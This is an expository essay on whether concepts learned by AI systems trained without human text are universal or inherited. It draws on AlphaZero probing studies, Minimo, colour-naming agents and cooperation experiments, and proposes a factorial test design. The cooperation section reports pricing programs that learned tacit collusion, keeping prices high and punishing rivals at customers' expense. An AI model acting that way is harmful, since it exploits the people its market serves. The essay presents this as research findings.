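AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network started with random parameters. For each position, the network assigned a probability to each legal move and predicted the result of the game. A search procedure used these outputs to explore continuations. Training then adjusted the network so that its predictions better matched the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. People supplied the rules, the learning method and the goal of winning, but no example games.

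McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote definitions of 116 others. They trained most of the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps into the network's training and then improved quickly. So the network had learned this information by playing, and a probe could not have extracted it from the board alone.

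In a longer preprint of the same study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report how much each piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. After 128,000 training steps, the values were close to those in beginners' books, where a rook is worth about five pawns and a bishop about three. The rules of chess help explain this, because a rook on an empty board attacks 14 squares from anywhere, while a bishop attacks between 7 and 13. Any strong chess player would probably have to learn that rooks are worth more than bishops.

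The rules of chess are conventions from one human tradition, however. Until the late fifteenth century, the piece that became the queen could move only one square diagonally, so a self-taught player of that game would have valued it much less. The piece values are a good candidate for a universal concept, but only among learners that play by the modern rules.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences seem to depend on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two popular third moves. McGrath and colleagues trained the network four times from different random starting points. Two networks gave one move a probability of 86 to 89 percent, and the other two gave the rival move 89 to 93 percent. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the moves. Among human players, we might attribute such a difference in preference to teachers or local fashion.

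AlphaZero also developed familiar chess ideas differently from human players. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the same move, and players later tried a wider range. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability and gradually stopped using most of them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search has produced a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents it as a direction $v$. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's representations after $t$ moves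 of the preferred and the worse sequence, then $v$ must satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

Suppose for simplicity that each representation has only two numbers. The preferred sequence gives (2, 5) and then (3, 6), while the worse one gives (4, 1) and then (5, 2). The direction (0, 1) satisfies the condition because the second number is always higher in the preferred sequence. Whatever that number measures is a candidate concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions that use few of the network's numbers.

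Many candidate concepts apply to only one position or repeat what players already know. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes two filters for removing them. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated a concept, could choose the final version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

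Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

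In one position, most players would continue their attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people's rules of thumb keep them from considering such plans. The concepts that passed the filters seem to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, which is some evidence that AlphaZero's concepts aren't wholly alien. But the first filter kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from examples, so the experiment reveals little about the ones that were filtered out.

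One of AlphaZero's lines contains a queen sacrifice, which the researchers count among the most beautiful ideas in chess. Training rewarded AlphaZero only for results, so a system can find moves that people admire without having any concept of beauty.

### An alien network trained on human games

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre. The best probes were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. The researchers concluded that the network's representations become increasingly alien in deeper layers, closer to the final choice of move.

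They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. A probe for well-placed knights, trained on ordinary chess, scored 84 percent on ordinary chess but 72 percent on Chess960. They attribute the drop to patterns the network memorised, but the probe itself might have learned features peculiar to ordinary positions.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on chess positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess. The network learned to predict Stockfish 16's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish's own evaluator had learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. People therefore influenced both the positions the network saw and, indirectly, the values it learned.

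When Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero for concepts from the same collection of puzzles, the concept directions satisfied 90 to 92 percent of the required comparisons in its late layers. The two studies used different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but a network can evidently play strongly and still represent human concepts. The result also counts against the idea that a lack of human data makes networks alien, because AlphaZero should then be the more alien of the two.

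A more mundane explanation is that late layers keep only the information needed to produce an answer. McGrath and colleagues found that information about threats also became harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggested that the network had either finished using it or stored it in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

### Conjectures from axioms

The networks that learned modular addition solved problems that people set. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that sets its own problems. Minimo starts with a transformer with random parameters and the axioms of either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory (the study of operations that can be combined and undone).

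Minimo writes a conjecture piece by piece. At each step, a program lists the pieces that could legally come next, so even the untrained network produces meaningful statements. The same network then guides a search for a proof. Training favours hard conjectures that Minimo can still prove. A conjecture counts as hard if the network gave a low probability to the steps that proved it. As the network improves, its old conjectures become easy, so it has to produce harder ones.

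Most proof searches fail, especially early on, but Minimo can still learn from them. If it derives a different statement from the one it was trying to prove, it treats the steps that led there as a proof of that statement. Poesia and colleagues call this hindsight relabelling, and used it to obtain hundreds of new true conjectures from failed searches.

Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a set of arithmetic exercises, although neither was in its training data. Practice on its own conjectures helped it solve problems that people consider worth teaching. It might not have thought of those theorems itself, though, because its reward depends on difficulty, and a long, tangled statement could score just as well as an elegant one. Gangloff's shared weights, by contrast, favoured theorems with short statements and long proofs.

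Minimo also has no step for defining a new concept, such as a prime number, and naming it for later use. People supplied its axioms, which contain a lot of earlier mathematical work. For example, mathematicians took decades to settle on the modern definition of a group, and in choosing it they decided which structures deserved study.

An older program, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, did form concepts. In the 1970s, it arrived at the definition of prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. It based its conjectures on examples and did not try to prove them. This is not fully independent evidence that primes are interesting, because Lenat had written a large set of rules about what to explore and what counted as interesting. In a 1984 paper with John Seely Brown, he also attributed part of the program's success to its programming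 language, Lisp, in which a small change to a mathematical definition often produced another meaningful one.

Later systems often start from human text again. In *STP* (2025), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma trained a model to pose and prove conjectures, but they started with a language model already trained on human mathematics. If its conjectures resemble useful theorems, inheritance from that earlier training is an obvious explanation.

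### Molecules and planets

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations were often very similar, even though some models received chemical structures as strings of letters and others received the positions of atoms in space. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate.

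This is better evidence for universal concepts than agreement between language models, because the behaviour of atoms doesn't depend on what people write about it. But people still invented the string notation and chose which substances to include. Many of the models also learned from similar approximate calculations in quantum physics, so they could share the errors of that method. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, so agreement can reflect shared limitations as well as shared knowledge.

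A smaller experiment makes the human contribution easier to see. *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on simulated observations of where the Sun and Mars appear from Earth to predict their later positions. The network learned to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although nobody had supplied the fact that planets orbit the Sun.

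But the researchers had allowed the network only two numbers to represent the situation, and had required each to change at a constant rate. The angles seen from the Sun meet this requirement, at least when the orbits are treated as circles. The position of Mars seen from Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The result therefore came largely from the researchers' preference for simple motion, though any learner with limited memory might benefit from the same preference.

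### Colour words between networks

Networks can also develop a vocabulary without learning a human language. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) gave one network a colour and had it send a symbol to a second network, which used the symbol to pick the colour from two options. The symbols had no meaning at first, and both networks learned from whether the choice was correct.

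The resulting vocabularies balanced simplicity and informativeness about as well as human colour vocabularies do. When continuously varying signals replaced separate symbols, the naming systems became more complex and less efficient. The balance may therefore come from having to communicate with separate words, which could affect any creature that uses them.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about where colour boundaries fall, because the researchers in effect gave the networks human colour vision. They used the colour chips from the World Color Survey and described them with coordinates designed to match how different colours look to people.

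### Cooperation without moral text

For morality, the closest comparison comes from agents that learn to cooperate for a reward. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
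| **First player defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get only 1 point each, while if both cooperate, they get 3 each.

Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another, so the game lasts 10 rounds on average. One player uses tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Against this player, always cooperating earns an expected $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ points. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of about 26.

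When the chance of another round is at least two thirds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than always cooperating. Below that, defecting at least some of the time does better. This argument doesn't depend on having a human body or culture, so it is plausible that many different learners would discover reciprocity.

But always defecting is also stable, because cooperating with a player who never cooperates earns 0 instead of 1. Which outcome learners reach can depend on how they learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary learning agents usually ended up defecting. Agents that accounted for how their actions would change the other agent's learning often arrived at tit for tat.

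The environment also affects what agents learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect apples in a simple video game, where each could temporarily remove the other with a beam. The agents learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce. The researchers chose how fast apples grew back and what the beam did, so they indirectly influenced how peaceful the agents became.

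A system can learn a stable strategy for cooperation without learning a moral concept. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices high and to punish any rival that cut its price. This cooperation is much like tit for tat, but it comes at the customers' expense. People would call it a cartel, and the programs had no way to represent what was wrong with it.

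Tit for tat needs only a record of the other player's last move, not the idea that betrayal is wrong. "Cooperate" and "defect" are the researchers' names for what might be two unlabelled buttons. An agent that learns only from its own points has no reason to spare a partner it will never meet again. A person who thinks betrayal is wrong can also apply that judgment to a last meeting, or to an infant or animal that could never retaliate.

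## How could a test separate the universal from the inherited?

Systems that learn without human text are mostly narrow, so much of the evidence about beauty and morality has to come from language models. These models share so much training text that it is hard to know how much evidence their agreement provides. Anthropologists had the same problem when comparing human societies in the nineteenth century.

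### Galton's problem

In 1888, Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent customs in about 350 societies. Some customs tended to occur together, and Tylor inferred that societies develop through the same stages. Francis Galton objected that societies also borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors. If ten societies have a custom because one ancestral society had it, they provide only one piece of evidence.

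The problem still affects research on nations. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated 236 nations with two characteristics that had no effect on each other. When nearby nations were strongly alike in both, a standard analysis found a false relationship in up to 77 percent of simulations, instead of the expected 5 percent. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations, controlling for distance and shared ancestry, half were compatible with no association.

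Some patterns survive these controls. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tested 191 proposed universals of grammar. One is that languages with the order subject, object, verb usually put words like "from" after the noun. Without controls, the data supported 174 of the proposed universals. Controls for ancestry and location reduced this to 89, and 60 of those passed a further test of whether the features had changed together as languages evolved.

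Language models can also resemble each other because they share a source or learned from one another. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models all learned from the web, either directly or through other models' output, and ask how much of what we know about language models is about this one dataset. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can link even the models of rival companies. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three other laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

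Other connections may be unknown to the public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the multiple-choice questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Methods from genetics may help uncover such links. *PhyloLM* (2024) used them to reconstruct the known family tree of five Mistral models. Researchers could then control for ancestry as Verkerk and colleagues did, although a simple tree can't represent a model that learned from several unrelated ones.

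### How many independent models are there?

Suppose $n$ models each give a measurement, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. If the measurements were independent, their average would have $1/n$ of the variance of a single one. With correlation, the fraction is $(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The models therefore provide as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

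Twenty models correlated at 0.9 count as $20/18.1$, or about 1.1, independent models. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is also about 1.1. Twenty models correlated at 0.1 would count as 6.9.

The best way to estimate $r$ is from the models' errors. Models may agree on a correct answer because it is correct, but a shared mistake usually needs another explanation. Three studies measured correlations between models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough estimates of quantities. The effective numbers for the last two studies come from applying the formula to their results.

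| Models | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges (five small models, each with two prompts) | Judging answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fifteen small models | Estimating quantities | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.5 |

The last correlation is 0.83 if one includes extreme quantities without adjustment. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Three such people would count as about 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

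Questions that might mislead any learner don't seem to explain the correlations between leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty for the smaller models, the correlation hardly changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. They also found that a different kind of model adds more information than another of the same kind. On one dataset, six leading models counted as 1.9 models, and adding five smaller ones raised this to 3.8.

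These figures are only a rough guide to beauty and morality, where there is no answer key for identifying errors. Correlations could be higher there because developers often reward the same polite and cautious answers. The average correlation can also be low even when a small group of models shares the same errors.

### What agreement is worth

The following example uses invented probabilities. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be universal or inherited, and two models would agree about it with probability 0.95 if it were universal. If they learned from the same text, they might agree with probability 0.9 even if it were inherited. By Bayes' theorem, their agreement raises the probability that the concept is universal only slightly:

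$$P(\text{universal} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.51$$

If the models had learned from independent corpora, they might agree about an inherited concept with probability 0.2. Agreement about a concept would then raise the probability that it is universal to about 0.83.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in both cases. Disagreement would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.33 for models that share a corpus, and to 0.06 for models with independent corpora.

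But the figure of 0.2 is too low for concepts that all people share. Suppose half of the inherited concepts are species-wide, and that models trained on independent human corpora would agree about these with probability 0.9. If the models agreed about a concept, the probability would then be 0.63 that it is universal, 0.30 that it is species-wide and 0.07 that it is culture-specific. Agreement between such models can therefore nearly rule out culture as the explanation, but it can't rule out the human body and brain.

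### A factorial design

A factorial experiment varies several factors in combination, so researchers can measure each factor's effect and whether it depends on the others. The factors here are the corpus's language, period and modality (text, images, sound or physical measurements), and the model's architecture, objective and post-training.

Changing one factor at a time can be misleading. Fu and colleagues compared two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, which are algorithms that adjust a network's parameters. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the probe score for a number's last digit from 72.1 to 85.4 percent in a transformer but lowered it from 80.1 to 76.7 percent in a network called Mamba-2. An experiment with transformers alone would have suggested that Muon always helps.

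Six factors with two settings each give 64 combinations. A standard selection of 16 is enough to estimate the effect of each factor without confusing it with the joint effect of two others, as long as joint effects of three or more factors are small. Some combinations can't exist, since photographs without captions have no language. Researchers would also have to train several models for each combination, each from a different random starting point, because the starting point can affect what a model learns, as it did with AlphaZero's choice of chess opening.

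*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) used a similar design to study why vision models resemble the brain. The resemblance increased with larger models, longer training and images closer to natural experience, and these factors interacted.

The table shows what should happen to a concept from each of the five sources when researchers change one factor and keep the model equally capable. "Changes" assumes that the two settings differ in a relevant way, but two languages, for example, may have the same convention.

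| Factor changed | World or logic | Human body and brain | Culture or period | Construction | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Period | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| Human text to measurements not designed for human senses | Stays | Changes | Changes | May change | May change |
| Architecture | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays |
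| Objective | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Post-training | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |

The first two sources lead to different predictions only when the modality changes, so researchers could train models on every human language and still be unable to tell a universal concept from a species-wide one. Changing the modality helps only if the new data contains the relevant information. Temperature readings, for example, can't show whether people share food.

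### Known cases as controls

Before applying the design to a disputed concept, researchers should check that it gives the right answer for concepts whose source they already know:

| Source | Known case | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| World or logic | Thirteen is prime | None of the factors |
| Human body and brain | Red and green light make yellow | Modality |
| Culture or period | One thousand is a round number | A corpus that uses another base |
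| Construction | "17" with and without a space are separate tokens | The tokeniser |
| Post-training | Avoiding round numbers when asked for a random one | Post-training |

If primality seemed to vary with the corpus, some of the models would probably be too weak for the test. If a model trained on a base-twelve corpus still treated one thousand as a round number, decimal text would probably have leaked into the corpus.

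Making the base-twelve corpus would take more than a change of notation. Researchers could rewrite every number, so that forty became "34", but forty would still occur unusually often because the original writers chose it as a round number. The peaks at periods 5 and 10 come partly from how often such numbers occur, so they would survive the rewriting. The new corpus would also have to mention multiples of twelve more often.

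### Baselines, ability and interventions

Even unrelated models will give similar answers to the same question, because the answers share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier claim that models converge on nearly the same creative writing. The original study had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity was only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded the original study's threshold of 0.8.

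Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. A test of beauty needs a similar baseline, such as two reviews of the same poem, one favorable and one unfavorable. Shuffling the items, as in null calibration, is too lenient here because it also removes the shared topic.

Researchers also have to compare models of similar ability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. If changing the corpus also makes a model less capable, that loss of ability could reduce its agreement with other models, whether the concepts being tested are universal or inherited.

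Equal ability doesn't guarantee similar representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared small networks that had reached similar accuracy on handwritten digits after different training histories. Their representations still differed after 50,000 more updates of shared training. The networks were very small, but the result is a reason to measure both answers and representations.

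To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers can intervene on the model, for example by adding moral directions to its activations, as Yu and colleagues did. Landau and Keren call for this kind of evidence.

A stricter test would transfer a direction between models. Researchers would find a direction for cruelty in a Chinese model, convert it with a rotation fitted on unrelated sentences, and add it to an English model. If the converted direction changed the English model's verdicts about cruelty more than a random direction of the same size did, the models would share something that both can use. The conversion may not even need paired examples. According to *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings between architectures without them.

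### Primes, consonance and accidents

To test whether primality is universal or inherited, researchers could train small networks on multiplication and division in several bases, and language models on text with every mention of primes removed. They could then use a probe to check whether the models' representations separate primes from other numbers.

A careless version of this test would seem to succeed even if the model had not learned to distinguish primes. Only 168 of the numbers from 0 to 999 are prime, so a probe that always answers "not prime" is right 83 percent of the time. Every prime except 2 and 5 also ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 in base ten, so the probe could use the last digit as a shortcut. A fairer test would use only numbers with those endings, 166 of which are prime and 234 not. Researchers could also move the model's representation of 91, which is $7 \times 13$, towards those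 of the primes and check whether the model stops treating it as divisible by 7. All of this is feasible today. Success would show that a learner can find the distinction between primes and other numbers without reading about it, but not that the learner finds primes interesting.

**The pleasantness of consonance.** Researchers could train separate audio networks on equal amounts of Western music, music without harmony, and natural sounds. The networks should receive raw sound waves, because many audio systems convert sound to a frequency scale that imitates human hearing. Researchers could then check whether each network represents two notes whose frequencies form a simple ratio as more like a single note than other pairs, as both American and Tsimane' listeners tend to hear them.

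Preference is harder to test, because a network that only predicts sound doesn't like or dislike anything. For each network, one could fit a formula to ratings of sounds on which Americans and the Tsimane' agree, such as laughter and gasps, and then apply it to chords. If the formula favoured consonance only in the network trained on Western music, the preference would probably be culture-specific. Small networks of this kind could be trained now, but there may be too few recordings of music without harmony to train large ones.

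**Excusing accidents.** Researchers could give language models pairs of stories in which someone causes the same harm on purpose or by accident, and measure how much harsher the verdict is when the harm is deliberate. The models should be trained on text from different languages and periods, with no post-training. Researchers would therefore compare the probabilities each model assigns to possible verdicts. They would first check that each model can correctly identify what the person in the story intended. As a baseline, they could measure how much the verdict shifts when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the weather.

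Parts of this test are possible with existing vintage models. But there is far too little text from Yasawa, where intentions had relatively little effect on people's judgments, to train a language model on that text alone.

Models trained on human writing can be compared with agents that learn only from rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a single accidental defection makes two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Agents that could recognise accidents would have a reason to ignore them, whatever their bodies were like. If they learned to ignore accidents, the distinction between accident and intention would be a good candidate for a universal concept. This result wouldn't settle whether an accident deserves less blame, because the agents need only predict what their partner will do next.

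### What the design cannot provide

No corpus by non-human authors exists. Researchers can record whales and birds, but nobody can yet interpret the recordings as judgments about beauty or right and wrong. Artificial agents can invent simple vocabularies, such as the colour words in the previous section, but people design the agents' world and decide what the agents need to talk about.

If the small model trained on old Chinese books failed to separate primes from other numbers, the result would also be ambiguous, because primality might not be universal or the model might be too weak to learn it. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same corpus and test them on control concepts as rare and difficult as primality. If the larger models learned the controls but not primality, weakness would be a less likely explanation, though still possible, because no two concepts are equally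 difficult in every way.

Finally, a rule can be universal among learners and still be false. Li Shanlan's mistaken test for primes gives the right answer for every number from 2 to 340, so very different learners that checked only those numbers could all adopt it. The counterexample 341 shows that the test is wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether there is anything comparable to check for morality.

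### Evolutionary debunking

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Sharon Street challenged this view in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the premise that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Parents who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants than those who did not. Charles Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

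Street asks realists how this evolutionary influence relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be remarkable luck if evolution had led us to true moral beliefs. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. If there is a relation, realists might claim that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. Street thinks it is simpler to say that caring for children helps them survive, whether or not it is true that parents ought to do it. She still thinks some things are valuable, but concludes that their value depends on the attitudes of those who value them.

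David Enoch gave one realist reply in 2010, arguing that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution would then have pushed us towards valuing something that really has value, even if our ancestors perceived no moral truth. Critics object that this assumes a moral claim to defend our moral beliefs. Realists can answer that any defence of eyesight also has to rely on the senses.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) instead appeal to reason. They argue that evolution favoured reasoning because it is useful in general, but that people could then use it to discover truths that did not help them reproduce. Their main example is the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since natural selection would more plausibly favour partiality towards relatives and allies. A debunker can reply that reasoning needs premises, some of which may come from evolved feelings.

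Realists also ask why the same argument wouldn't undermine arithmetic. The usual answer is that arithmetic helped our ancestors because it was true. If two lions went behind a bush and one came out, someone who thought two minus one was zero might be eaten. Justin Clarke-Doane (2012) points out that this explanation needs only facts about lions, not numbers that exist independently. So the explanation doesn't give realists about numbers a clear advantage over moral realists.

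Today's language models add almost nothing to this dispute, because they learned their moral judgments from people, who are themselves products of evolution. Moral agreement among learners trained without human text would be more relevant. It would weaken the suggestion that we value what we do only because of our particular history, which should encourage realists.

But Street's simpler explanation could apply to those learners too. If agents learn reciprocity because it earns points, the reward has the same role as natural selection, and neither explanation requires moral truth. Disagreement among the learners would fit Street's view well. Realists could still say that some of the learners were morally blind, but they would need a reason other than the disagreement itself.

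The most useful evidence for realists would be learners agreeing on a judgment that brought them no benefit, such as sparing a partner who could never retaliate. But a learner with limited memory might treat all agents alike because one rule is shorter than a list of exceptions. Impartiality, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer regard as a discovery of reason, could then arise in many learners simply because it is easy to store.
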